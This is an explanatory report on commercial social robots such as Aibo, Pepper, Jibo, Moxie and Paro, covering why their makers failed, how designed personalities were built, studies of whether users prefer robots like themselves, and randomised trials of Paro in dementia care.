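# What commercial social robots revealed about designed personality, attachment and deception

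## What were the commercial social robots, and what became of them?

A social robot is a physical robot whose main function is to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. This excludes robot vacuum cleaners, whose main function is cleaning, and smart speakers, which talk but have no body to move. The first social robot to sell widely was Aibo, a robot dog that Sony released in 1999. Over the next 25 years, other companies offered a robot seal for care homes, a chest-high humanoid, several small machines for the table or living-room floor, and a talking companion for children. Most of these products have left the market, and several of their makers no longer exist.

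The robots all had a designed personality, which is a stable pattern of manner, mood and response that a maker builds into a product so that users perceive a character. Makers hoped that owners would grow attached. Attachment is an emotional bond to one particular robot, shown by seeking its company and feeling distress at losing it. Dependence is narrower and worse, because it is reliance that impairs a person's life or displaces contact with other people. An owner who greets a robot dog every morning and would miss it is attached, and becomes dependent if they stop seeing friends because the dog is company enough. Frequent use alone does not establish either.

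The table gives launch prices. Its column on servers covers computers that the maker ran and that the robot reached over the internet.

| Robot and maker | On sale from | Price | Intended user | What it could do | Maker's servers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aibo (Sony) | 1999 | ¥250,000 or $2,500 | Enthusiasts at home | Walk, chase a ball, react to touch and sound | Apparently not needed | Ended 2006 |
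| Paro (AIST and Intelligent System, Japan) | 2005 | About $6,000 in the US | People with dementia, care homes | Seal that moves and cries when stroked or spoken to | Not needed | Two decades on the market |
| Pepper (Aldebaran and SoftBank) | 2015 for homes | ¥198,000 plus ¥14,800 a month | Families, shops | Talk, gesture, hold eye contact | Needed for speech recognition | Production halted 2020; Aldebaran liquidated 2025 |
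| Cozmo (Anki) | 2016 | $180 | Children | Small vehicle with a face; plays games | Not needed, but needs a phone app | Anki closed 2019 |
| Jibo (Jibo) | 2017 | $899 | Families | Recognise faces, swivel, chat, answer questions | Needed | Company closed 2018; a later owner closed 2023 |
| Kuri (Mayfield Robotics, part of Bosch) | Announced 2017 | About $700 | Families | Roam the house, film, chirp | Cancelled before it mattered | Cancelled 2018 |
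| Aibo, relaunched (Sony) | 2018 | ¥198,000; $2,899 in the US with a cloud plan | Households, older people | Recognise faces, learn tricks, change with its owner | Needed for set-up and stored memories | Japan sales ending; US sales continue |
| Vector (Anki) | 2018 | $250 | Adults and families | Roam a desk, answer questions | Needed for voice | Anki closed 2019 |
| Lovot (Groove X) | 2019 | About ¥300,000 plus a monthly plan | Households in Japan | Warm, wheeled, wordless; seeks hugs | Partly | Third model 2024 |
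| Moxie (Embodied) | 2020 | $1,500 with a year's content | Children of about 6 to 9 | Talk, lead games and exercises | Needed | Embodied closed 2024 |
| ElliQ (Intuition Robotics) | 2022 | About $250 plus a subscription | Older people living alone | Start conversations, give reminders | Needed | Still a current example in 2026 |

### Sony's two dogs

Sony's first batch of Aibos was limited to 3,000 for Japan and 2,000 for the United States. The Japanese batch sold out in 20 minutes, according to Kids Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999). Ryall's *RIP Aibo* puts total sales at more than 150,000 by 2006, when Sony dropped the line in a wider restructuring. Frédéric Kaplan, who had worked on Aibo at Sony's Paris laboratory, guessed 200,000 in an interview for Bartneck's *Why do all social robots fail in the market?* (2020), but said he had no exact figures. Either number is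 large for a social robot, but Sony still didn't want to keep the business. Kaplan's explanation is that Sony had expected other large firms to enter the market, and none did.

Sony brought aibo back in January 2018. Fortune (2017) reported that the new model would use cloud computing to develop its personality. Sony sold 20,000 units in six months and has not published a total since. On 25 June 2026 it announced that Japanese sales would end when stock ran out (CP24, *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’*, 2026). Sony continues to provide technical support, parts and the cloud plans that store each dog's memories, and it still sells the dog in the United States for more than $3,000. It called the decision part of a "review" of its future business (Kyodo News, *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan*, 2026). It told reporters that the aibo business would go on but gave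 no details of a successor.

### Pepper

Pepper had the strongest backing. SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications and investment group, bought the French robot maker Aldebaran in 2012 and marketed Pepper from 2014 as a home companion and shop assistant. Consumer sales opened in June 2015 at ¥198,000 for the robot, plus ¥14,800 a month for cloud voice recognition and an app store (Siegel, 2015, *SoftBank to sell Pepper Robot to consumers from June 20*). The home plan ran for three years under its terms of use (SoftBank Robotics, *Pepper for Home 基本プラン 利用規約*). At the advertised rate, that came to ¥532,800, more than two and a half times the price of the robot.

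SoftBank halted assembly of Pepper in August 2020 after unsold robots piled up. Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021), in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions*, put the number made at 27,000. Aldebaran counted 17,000 sold, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025), which is consistent with a large unsold stock. Owners noticed the decline before Aldebaran failed. By late 2022, software updates had stopped and replacement batteries had sold out everywhere, according to Human-Robot Interaction Podcast's *Aldebaran Again* (2022).

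By then SoftBank had sold the French business to the German firm United Robotics Group, which stopped funding it in 2024. Demaitre (2025), in *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership*, reports an operating loss of about $29 million the year before. Aldebaran went into liquidation on 2 June 2025, with the loss of 106 jobs, and the Chinese company Maxvision paid €900,000 at auction for its equipment and materials, according to Eurofound's *Aldebaran, Bankruptcy in France* (2025). The Robot Report adds that the deal included the intellectual property for Pepper and Nao, Aldebaran's smaller walking robot. Maxvision's new French subsidiary, Maxtronics, says its purpose is to continue developing, selling and supporting Nao, and its statement doesn't mention Pepper. United Robotics Group's *Successor to NAO and Pepper*, a page advertising a replacement, tells owners that they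 can run their Peppers for as long as hardware and spare parts allow.

### Why most of the companies failed

People in the field discuss Jibo more than any other commercial social robot, because its founders seemed to have every advantage. Cynthia Breazeal of MIT, a pioneer of research on sociable robots, launched it on Indiegogo in 2014. The crowdfunding campaign raised $3.7 million, venture capital brought the total to more than $60 million, and *Time* named the robot among the best inventions of 2017. Delivery took more than three years, and in that time Amazon released its Echo smart speaker. *Goodnight, Sweet Bot* notes that the Echo undercut Jibo's $899 price by nearly $700. The company closed in November 2018, about a year after its first deliveries.

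The comparison with the speaker hurt Jibo because a speaker could do much of what Jibo did, such as fetching answers from the web, reporting the weather and adding numbers. Robert Cheek, a robotics analyst at Hyundai whom Bartneck interviewed, observed that Jibo took pictures, monitored a room and talked, and that none of this needed motors. Kaplan pointed out that cameras and processors keep getting cheaper but good motors stay expensive, at least at the volumes in which robot dogs sell. In *Jibo's goodbye*, Meekins (2019) writes that his own teams had cut the cost of home robots until the machines did too little for a typical user to want one.

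Price cannot be the whole explanation, though. Anki sold a robot for $250 and had reportedly raised over $180 million, but it still shut down in 2019. *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest article in IEEE Spectrum by a social-robotics researcher who had closed his own start-up, emphasizes what happened after the first weeks. The robots handled each exchange separately, so users could not refer back to yesterday's conversation, and the robots' repertoire soon felt canned. A smart speaker with the same limits survived because it was part of a larger service with music, shopping and thousands of outside developers. Jibo's makers had also hoped to attract outside developers, but few would write software for such a small number of owners.

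Others blame promises and expectations that the robots could not meet. Tomas Concha, who led the attempt to revive Jibo, told Bartneck that the original campaign had over-promised and had tried to please every member of a household at once. Amro Najjar, who studied several of the failures, thought films and advertising had set expectations that speech recognition could not meet, and that a humanlike body raised them further. SoftBank's executives recalled that when Pepper first appeared, people often asked whether it could vacuum.

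All of this comes from people in the industry, some of them with a product to defend, and it fits some robots better than others. Sony and Groove X sold Aibo and Lovot mainly as pet-like companions, so a cheap speaker was no substitute for them. Paro went to care homes, which had a problem they would pay to ease. Intuition Robotics tested ElliQ with older people in Florida and California before selling it, and aimed it only at older people, which The Robot Report contrasted with Jibo in 2018. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) still used ElliQ as its example of a companion machine for older people, but reported that for many older adults the nearest thing to a care robot is a voice-assistant speaker. Competition from speakers most hurt companies that had sold a robot's personality as a better way to get information such as the weather forecast. The failure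 of such a robot is weak evidence about whether its owners liked the personality.

### From scripts to language models

The talking robots of this period worked from scripts. Software turned the user's speech into text, matched the text to one of a fixed set of requests or topics, and played a line written in advance, with an accompanying gesture. Anything the writers had not foreseen produced a stock reply or a change of subject. The writers therefore had to keep adding new material to hold an owner's interest.

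Embodied, an American start-up, accepted that cost when it introduced Moxie in 2020. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, said that children take to a robot at once and then quickly lose interest. Ackerman reports in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that 20 people were writing material, with twelve weeks' worth due at launch and a full year's planned. The company used conversations supplied by about a hundred families to identify topics a child was likely to raise, such as school, friends, bullying and doctors. After the first year, parents were to pay $60 a month for new content.

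By 2023 Embodied had connected Moxie to a large language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. Moxie's software sent the conversation so far, along with written instructions about how Moxie should behave, to a model on a remote computer, and the robot spoke the model's reply instead of a prepared line. Moxie could now handle follow-up questions and topics that no writer had planned. ElliQ's maker made the same change soon afterwards. Moxie falls between the scripted robots and today's language-model companions, which are chatbots, apps and toys that run on such a model and that people use for friendship or emotional support.

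The change made every sentence depend on a connection, because models of that quality were far too large for the processor in a toy. Every minute of talk also cost the company money. In 2020 Embodied had said, in relation to privacy, that 90 percent of Moxie's processing took place on the robot. That figure is a poor guide to how the robot would work without a connection, because if the remaining tenth composes its speech, Moxie could still move its arms but could not hold a conversation.

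### Which robots can outlive their makers

A robot that stores its program in its own memory keeps working after its maker goes bankrupt. Any function that relies on sending sound to the maker's servers and getting an answer back stops once nobody pays for the servers.

The first Aibo appears to have been self-contained, since Sony's 1999 announcement lists a pre-recorded Memory Stick in the box and no online service. Kaplan was still using his Aibo for demonstrations in 2020, when it was almost 15 years old. Such robots stop working when they wear out. Sony stopped repairing the old Aibos (Ryall dates the end of support to 2013, iFixit to 2014), and parts soon grew scarce.

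Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* reported that in March 2019 Jibo robots played their owners a farewell speech, which said that the servers would soon shut down and that this would limit what Jibo could do. By then, an investment firm had bought the technology. A subsidiary of the Japanese telecommunications group NTT acquired it in 2020 and planned to offer it to hospitals, insurers and schools, but the subsidiary closed in 2023. Bartneck (2024), in *Jibo is dead (again)*, considered this the end of Jibo.

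Many later products fall between these cases. Without Anki's servers, Vector could still drive around a desk but could not answer questions. The relaunched Aibo walks and sees with its own hardware, but according to Sony's *Help Guide*, owners set it up through Sony's app with a Sony account, and resetting the dog permanently erases its memories of its owner. If Sony closed the service, an owner who had to reset the dog could not complete the set-up described in the guide.

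A robot that depends on a server can still work after the server shuts down if someone else writes a new one. Hobbyists did this for Vector. As Embodied closed in December 2024, it helped Moxie's owners run a substitute at home. Both solutions require the user, or a friend, to have some technical skill. Pepper has lasted best in places where people with that skill work. In February 2026, eight months after Aldebaran's liquidation, a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam (2026) was connecting a Pepper to its network and planning to load an older version of the robot's operating system.

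## How was a robot's personality designed, and did users respond to it?

A robot's personality came from design choices about its body, the rules that selected its next movement, where its face pointed, who spoke first, and the story its maker told about it. Every maker combined several of these, but each of the best-known products relied heavily on one or two, which shows fairly clearly how each technique works.

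### Body and species

Paro was modelled on a seal because most people know too little about seals to find fault with a robotic one. Takanori Shibata, the Japanese engineer who invented it, first pictured a large, fur-covered egg, according to *Pleased to meet you* (Stock, 2023). He then built dog, cat and seal versions and asked people to judge them.

Shibata and Tanie (2001), in *Emergence of Affective Behaviors through Physical Interaction*, report that handling the robot cat generally improved people's opinion of it, but some severely criticised its build because they were comparing it with cats they had known. Most people had never met a harp seal, so they had nothing to compare the robot seal with and judged it by how it responded in their hands. The cat and the seal were separate machines, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of species, but Shibata later gave these psychological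 tests as his reason for choosing an animal unfamiliar to the public.

The rest of Paro's body is designed to encourage touch. A soft sensor under the white fur registers where and how hard someone presses, a heater keeps the body warm, and the voice comes from recordings of real seal pups. Each eyelid moves separately, which gives the face most of its expression. In 2008 Shibata and three colleagues published ratings from 1,854 questionnaires, completed by visitors who had handled Paro at exhibitions in seven countries. Visitors in every country gave high marks to "cute", "I want to pet it" and "like". The scores are probably generous, because the visitors had come to see new technology, had just heard a presentation about Paro's purpose and had agreed to fill in a form.

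*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examined how much of the response to a robot is due to its body alone. Some people with dementia received a working Paro, and others received the same seal with its robotics switched off. The working seal had a clear advantage only in how much people looked at it and talked to it.

### Drives and moods

Sony built Aibo's character mainly out of drives. A drive is a number in the program that changes with time and events and makes some behaviours more likely. Sony's *It's a robot, but it develops*, a page from the manual for one of the original Aibos, lists five "instincts": love, searching, movement, recharging and sleep. It says the convergence of these instincts "becomes noticeable" as the robot's personality.

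Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who worked with Sony, writes in *Moving Up the Food Chain* that the robot's software tracked internal variables such as hunger and thirst and computed three quantities from its overall state. Pleasantness was high while the variables stayed within a set range. Arousal followed the time of day and rose with surprises. Confidence depended on how certain the robot was of what it had recognised. Six basic emotions, such as happiness and fear, each had a position in the space these quantities defined. The program chose a behaviour to fit both its current state and what its sensors detected, so the robot might chase a ball in the morning and ignore it in the evening. Sony's engineers also made the choice partly random and let an owner's reactions change the probabilities.

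Giving a robot a temperament can take very little programming. Suppose a robot dog stores one number, its need for attention, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 each minute. Whenever someone pets the dog, the number falls by 40. When it reaches 60, the dog walks over to its owner, who always pets it once. The dog first approaches after 60 minutes. Petting lowers the number to 20, so the dog returns every 40 minutes after that. It makes five visits in a four-hour evening, and most owners would call it aloof.

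If the rate rises from 1 point a minute to 4 and everything else stays the same, the dog first approaches after 15 minutes and returns every 10. It makes 23 visits in the same evening, so it seems clingy to its owner.

The gap between visits is the number of points that petting removes, divided by the number added each minute. The threshold doesn't affect this gap. Lowering the aloof dog's threshold from 60 to 50 would make the first visit ten minutes earlier, but later visits would still be 40 minutes apart, so the change would do little to make the dog more affectionate. Moods can be represented as slower, temporary changes to the same numbers. If a loud noise doubled the aloof dog's rate for a few hours, the dog would visit every 20 minutes during that time and then return to every 40. Its owner would probably say that the noise had upset it.

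Real robots have worked on much the same principle. Arkin's group gave a six-legged robot, modelled on a praying mantis, a hunger level that rose steadily and went back to zero when the robot reached an object that stood for prey. In another project the group modelled attachment, using research on how infants stay close to their mothers. The robot's pull towards its "object of attachment" (in one test, a tree) was a product:

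pull = N × α × φ(C) × D

Here N is the normal maximum, φ(C) grows as the robot's comfort level C falls, and D grows with distance from the object. The researchers set α, the strength of the bond, by hand. A value of 0 removed the attachment behaviour, 1 represented an ordinary bond, and higher values produced a stronger pull.

Sony's help page *aibo's personality* gives two examples of personalities for the current robot dog. A "Clingy" aibo likes people and does playful tricks, while a "Wild" one pays little attention to others. Another help page, *aibo's desires and emotions*, attributes the dog's friendliness to a desire for affection, which makes it come over, try to play, or whimper when left alone. Earlier Aibos could grow into one of several preset adult characters. Those described in *Adult stage*, from an older Sony manual, include a cheerful Aibo, an adventurer, and a selfish one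 that does not obey. The current dog takes about three years to mature, and Sony tells owners that its tricks and the strength of its desires change as it does.

Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues, at the University of Hertfordshire and elsewhere, tested how people respond to a needy robot. *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions* describes their set-up, in which an Aibo robot dog explored a children's play mat. New sights raised its arousal level, and when the level was high it called for a person, who could comfort it or leave it to cope. In one experiment, adults met a needy version that called often and a more independent version that seldom did. They noticed the difference, gave the needy one more care, and liked it better. The session was short, though, and someone who lives with a robot that often seeks attention may come to feel differently.

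### Gaze, greetings and roles

Jibo had no limbs or fur, so its character depended on appearing to pay attention to people. It was about a foot tall and swivelled to point its round screen at whoever was there. It could recognise a face and greet its owner without waiting for a command, which made it seem to have noticed the person, whereas a smart speaker stays silent until someone says its name. Julie Carpenter, a researcher who studies how people interact with new technologies, explains in WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* that when something moves in a person's space with apparent purpose, the person associates it with awareness or goals, even if they know that it has very little autonomy.

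A robot that speaks first can interrupt people at bad times, because recognising a face is much easier than working out whether the person wants to talk. Christal White, a Jibo owner in Texas, told the same reporters that the robot danced and played word games with her children but sometimes interrupted her conference calls. After more than two years, it had started to annoy her.

Moxie's makers cast it as a friend who learned from the child. They gave it large green eyes, a rounded head and the voice of a boy of about eight. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe in *I don't Want You to Die* that the voice made it easy for children to see Moxie as a friend rather than an authority figure. The story around the robot had the same effect. Moxie had missions to complete, on themes such as kindness and empathy, and needed the child's help to learn about human life, so the child became the teacher.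 A seven-year-old who would resist a lesson on taking turns may be willing to explain turn-taking to a robot that doesn't understand it.

The role also helped the writers handle refusals and limit session length. Ackerman reports that if a child said "I don't want to help you", Moxie would gently insist, move on, and return to the subject later. Embodied wanted sessions to last 15 to 20 minutes, so if a child tried to do too much at once, Moxie became tired and went to sleep. This served the same purpose as a parental time limit but looked like part of the character.

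SoftBank gave Pepper a child's height, a high voice and a naive manner, and promoted it as a robot that could read feelings from a person's face and voice. Emotion-recognition software assigns a label, such as "sad", to what the camera and microphone pick up, and the program uses that label to choose a line or gesture. The label doesn't include why the person is sad, but a kind remark at the right moment can make the robot seem to know. Its childish manner also makes a wrong remark easier to excuse.

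### A character that changes with its owner

The newest design, the Familiar, is a furry robot that does not speak. It comes from Familiar Machines and Magic, whose team includes engineers from Disney, Boston Dynamics and iRobot. Colin Angle, iRobot's former chief executive, unveiled the prototype in May 2026. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) reports that its makers say it learns the routines and moods of the people in a household, and that its personality develops with the relationship. It might nuzzle someone who seems stressed. If someone has been staring at a phone for a long time, it comes over and invites them to get up.

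Aibo's personality also changed with how people treated it. The Familiar's makers add a different trigger for approaching people. The invented dog above approaches when its own need reaches 60, whereas a Familiar is supposed to approach when its owner has been still for too long. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder, says the robot succeeds if you end up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". That is a better target than hours of use, but it is still only a target. The company expects to start selling the robot in 2027, and the description of its abilities comes from the people building it.

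### Did users notice, and which personality did they like?

In *Can Robots Manifest Personality?* (2006), Kwan Min Lee, Wei Peng, Seung-A Jin and Chang Yan programmed an Aibo robot dog to act either extroverted or introverted through its sounds, lights and movements. Forty-eight people, some extroverts and some introverts, each spent time with one version. Participants recognised the intended personality. They enjoyed the Aibo more when its personality was the opposite of their own, and rated it as more intelligent and more attractive as company. The researchers traced this preference to social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, which was stronger when the personalities differed.

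Psychologists call a preference for one's opposite "complementarity attraction". Most earlier research on people, and on people using computers, had pointed to "similarity attraction", a preference for those like oneself. The Aibo study spread 48 people over four combinations of person and dog, so each group had only about a dozen members and the result needed repeating.

Later studies of robots found the opposite on average. Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), pooled 13 studies with 980 participants and found that people accepted a robot more readily when its personality matched theirs. The correlation was 0.24 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.43), which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in acceptance. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, which suggests that matching helps in some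 settings and has little effect or does harm in others.

The pooled effect was statistically significant for people aged 45 to 64 but not for younger adults, and Esterwood and colleagues advise designers of robots for older adults to take note of this. The support for that advice is thin, because the data on the older group come from two studies and the estimate for younger adults is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect.

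A small experiment with Pepper suggests one reason for the conflict, which is that people differ in whether they prefer a robot with a personality like their own. In *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality?*, Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues played five of Pepper's stock gestures, such as cheering and pointing, at three speeds and three sizes each. Thirty people watched all 45 versions. They rated the robot's personality and their own on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and rated how likeable, lifelike, intelligent and safe the robot seemed. Fifteen of them gave better ratings to gestures whose personality seemed close to their own. Nine preferred gestures that seemed unlike them, two showed a mixture, and four showed no effect.

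If people divide in this way, a study that averages over everyone can find similarity attraction, its opposite or nothing, depending on who signs up. But the same person supplied every rating, and someone may see more of themselves in a gesture because they like it. The participants also only watched Pepper and didn't talk to it or do a task with it.

Later studies have not settled whether people prefer robots with personalities like their own. Kabacińska, Dosso and Vu (2025), in *Influence of user personality traits and attitudes on interactions with social robots*, reviewed 56 articles and found an association between extraversion and a preference for robots with similar traits, but they could not draw a firm conclusion because samples were small and measures inconsistent. Research on chatbots is also mixed. *Vibe Check* (2025) cites early experiments in which people liked a computer more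 when its personality matched theirs, and a later test of a text-based health assistant in which matching made no significant difference. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), introverts gave an introverted chatbot lower ratings for warmth, trust and competence, while extroverts rated it more favourably. Lee and his colleagues had found something similar with a robot dog in 2006.

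I would put more weight on something else these experiments have in common: nearly all of them vary extraversion.

 

Agreeableness may be the trait that matters most to users. *Designing Empathetic Companions* (2025) describes open-ended conversations with Navel, a robot that displayed combinations of conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Participants could perceive all three traits even in combination. Agreeableness did the most to increase trust, empathy and enjoyment. Conscientiousness seemed to affect whether people trusted the robot's ability, but participants still wanted a relationship with a distracted robot. Questionnaires designed for people may leave out traits that matter in a machine. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) uses a scheme that adds humour, honesty, serviceability and artificiality to the human traits.

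A designer can therefore expect users to notice a robot's personality, at least in a first meeting, but has no reliable rule for choosing one to suit a particular user. Making the robot as extraverted as the user will please some people and put others off.

### When the character promises more than the machine can do

A robot that turns, makes eye contact and greets its owner by name leads the owner to expect that it will understand the reply. The scripted robots often could not, since they could follow only a narrow range of speech despite having many ways to show interest. Advertising raised expectations further. Sony's *AIBO Brochure* promised that the dog would become "your best friend", while Sony's current help page says only that aibo understands speech "to some extent".

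People form expectations of a robot from its appearance before it does anything. Nathan Dennler, a researcher at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people pictures or descriptions of 165 robots and asked what each reminded them of and what they would expect from it.

Stock reports that people found animal-like robots the warmest and least discomforting. They expected such a robot to fill the role of a pet and did not expect it to do the dishes. An animal body can therefore lower expectations to a level the robot can meet, provided people don't know the animal too well. People know cats well, so a robot cat that cannot purr or lick falls short of what they expect.

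One way to limit users' expectations was to model a robot on an animal they had never lived with. Pleo, a robot dinosaur released in 2006, is modelled on a week-old Camarasaurus. Michael Suguitan tried a different approach with Blossom, a robot that people assemble themselves and cover with a knitted or crocheted skin. He thought that hard white plastic made people expect a super-intelligent machine, and that a homemade look would lower their expectations and help them bond with the robot.

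Leaving out speech largely removes the most demanding expectation of a robot, that it will understand what people say. In the seven-country survey of Paro, visitors in Britain, Sweden and Italy were less keen than others to talk to the robot seal. Shibata and his colleagues thought this was probably because Paro did not yet understand their languages. They did not test that explanation, but if they were right, some people still hoped Paro would understand them.

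Talking robots needed other ways to avoid disappointing users. Embodied limited Moxie to social and emotional lessons, and Ackerman contrasted this narrow focus with the "inevitably disappointing" general robot friend. A childlike character also helps, because people forgive a child for misunderstanding. A period of growth helps too. Owners of the original Aibo could choose to start with a newborn puppy, whose clumsiness would look like a sign of youth.

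A robot's moods can hide its faults almost too well. If a "selfish" Aibo ignores a command, its owner cannot easily tell whether its program made it disobey or its microphone missed the words. An owner who mistakes the fault for temperament still sees a character in the robot, but learns less about what it can do. Whether this amounts to deception is a separate dispute, and it matters little when a robot dog misses a call to fetch. A childlike talking robot missing a remark about bullying is more serious. Embodied used software rather than Moxie's charm to handle such remarks, checking what a child said for trigger words and signs of intent and alerting the parents through their app.

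## Did the robots help the people they were sold to?

Researchers have tested Paro in more trials than any other commercial social robot. In the largest, held in Queensland, Australia, in 2014 and 2015, Moyle and colleagues recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities. They randomised whole facilities because residents who live together would have seen and handled one another's seals. Nine facilities received Paro, ten received the same seal with its robotics disabled, and nine continued their usual care.

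Residents in the first two groups each had a seal to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. An assistant handed it over with a short scripted introduction and then left. In earlier trials of Paro, a person had led the sessions, so nobody could tell how much of the benefit came from the robot and how much from the person's company.

### The working seal and the disabled seal

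Unlike a resident in usual care, a resident who receives Paro gets a visitor, an afternoon activity, something soft to hold that weighs about as much as a newborn baby, and a machine that moves and cries in response to them. If they cheer up, any of these could be the reason. The disabled seal provides everything except the responses. This makes it an active control, a comparison condition that lacks only the feature under test. Any difference between the two groups with seals is therefore due to the robotics, including all the behaviour that Paro's designers programmed.

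Over the ten weeks, the working seal beat the disabled one only in how much residents looked at it and talked to it. Researchers usually express such a gap as an effect size:

effect size = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ from one another, so an effect size of 1 means the groups are as far apart as a typical person is from the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The effect was 0.61 for looking and 0.29 for talking. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen resident with the working seal would look at it more than a randomly chosen resident with the disabled one about 67 times in 100. For talking, the figure is 58 in 100. If there were no effect, it would be 50.

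Some of the working seal's advantage was novelty. In the first week, residents showed more pleasure with it than with the disabled seal (an effect of 0.59), but by the fifth week there was no reliable difference. Residents looked more at the working seal throughout, although they looked at both seals less as the weeks went by. Five weeks after the sessions stopped, the researchers found little sign of any lasting effect.

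Both seals did better than usual care on some measures of mood. Residents spent less time with a neutral expression, and those with Paro showed slightly more pleasure. Paro also reduced agitation observed on video compared with usual care, but the effect was only 0.12. The disabled seal produced about three-fifths of that reduction, which was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. The difference between the two seals was not significant either. Any extra benefit of the robotics for agitation was probably small, though the trial does not rule one out. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home with limited resources could use a soft toy instead, which is sensible given that Paro costs about $6,000.

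They also saw a possible harm in a small rise in anger in both groups with seals during the early weeks. In the videos, the anger came from a few residents and was not aimed at the seal. Some were annoyed that it had interrupted them, some that other residents kept handling it, and some that the assistant took it away. This last annoyance may have been an early sign of attachment.

### Why two measures of agitation disagreed

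Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about each resident's agitation, which showed no difference between any of the three groups. The questionnaire asked how often the resident had shown 14 kinds of agitated behaviour over the past two weeks, whereas the video coders compared the 15 minutes before a session with the 15 minutes during it. Three sessions a week come to 45 minutes, less than 1 percent of a resident's waking hours, so a seal could calm someone completely while they held it and still barely change their two-week rating.

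Many staff also did not complete the questionnaire, especially in week ten, and the published change scores cover only 209 of the 415 residents. To fill gaps, the researchers carried forward each resident's last available score. This method is cautious, but it records no change for anyone whose later form is missing, so it can hide a real difference. Together, the two results suggest that Paro calmed some residents slightly during a session, but there is no good evidence that they stayed calmer afterwards.

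### Loneliness, and relief for staff

Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) ran a smaller trial in Auckland, New Zealand, reported in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*. They randomly assigned 40 residents of one care facility either to group sessions with Paro, twice a week for 12 weeks, or to the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group.

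The facility had a resident dog, so the researchers also watched how people behaved around the dog and the robot seal. Residents talked to and touched the seal more than the dog, and more of them joined in conversation about it. This suggests a robot might reduce loneliness partly by giving people something to talk about with each other. A seal that was switched off might do some of this too, but the trial had no group that received one. The seal's novelty may also explain some of the difference, since the dog was already familiar to residents.

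Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, tested Paro with little staff involvement in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff put the robot on a table in the day room, announced that it was there, and took it away an hour later. They stepped in only to help someone reach it or to stop one resident from keeping it. Operational constraints limited the trial to a month, while earlier studies often ran for five weeks to three months.

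One group of homes held one session a week and the other held three. Among the 85 residents in the analysis, the burden that care workers reported fell by 3.3 points more in the group with three (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). That interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, so the real difference could be close to zero. The severity of residents' symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups.

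I would not rely heavily on the result about burden. The pandemic stopped the trial early, leaving a 59 percent chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. The groups also differed from the start, with milder symptoms in the homes that used Paro three times a week. Staff rated their own burden and knew how often Paro was used. Every group had the robot, so an hour with any other absorbing object might have helped as much. Shibata, who invented Paro, co-wrote the paper but took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

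### What the trials show when combined

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate trials into an average. It covers 34 reports of randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including older people with dementia, autistic children and children in hospital. Several reports describe the same people, including four from the Australian Paro trial. After allowing for the overlaps that Kim and Jeon list, there are at most 27 separate groups of participants. Kim and Jeon took care not to count any group twice in the same average.

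Their measure, Hedges' g, is the effect size described above with a small correction for small samples. Positive values favour the robot.

| Outcome | Trials | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
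| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |

Only the first outcome is statistically significant, because only its confidence interval excludes zero. Neuropsychiatric symptoms, which often accompany dementia, include delusions, anxiety, apathy and aggression. Scores on the Australian agitation questionnaire had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so an effect of 0.44 would be a difference of 4 or 5 points on a scale from 14 to 70.

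The confidence interval concerns the average over all settings. Someone deciding whether to buy a robot for one care home needs to know what it is likely to do there, and homes differ. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average. τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. The multiplier t depends on the number of trials and is 2.57 for six. For neuropsychiatric symptoms, SE is about 0.16 and τ² is 0.088. The confidence interval leaves out τ, so it extends about 0.41 on each side of the average. With τ included, the square root is 0.34 and the interval extends 0.86 on each side, from −0.42 to 1.30. On these figures, the true effect would be below zero in about one new setting in eight, meaning that residents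 there would do worse with the robot than without it.

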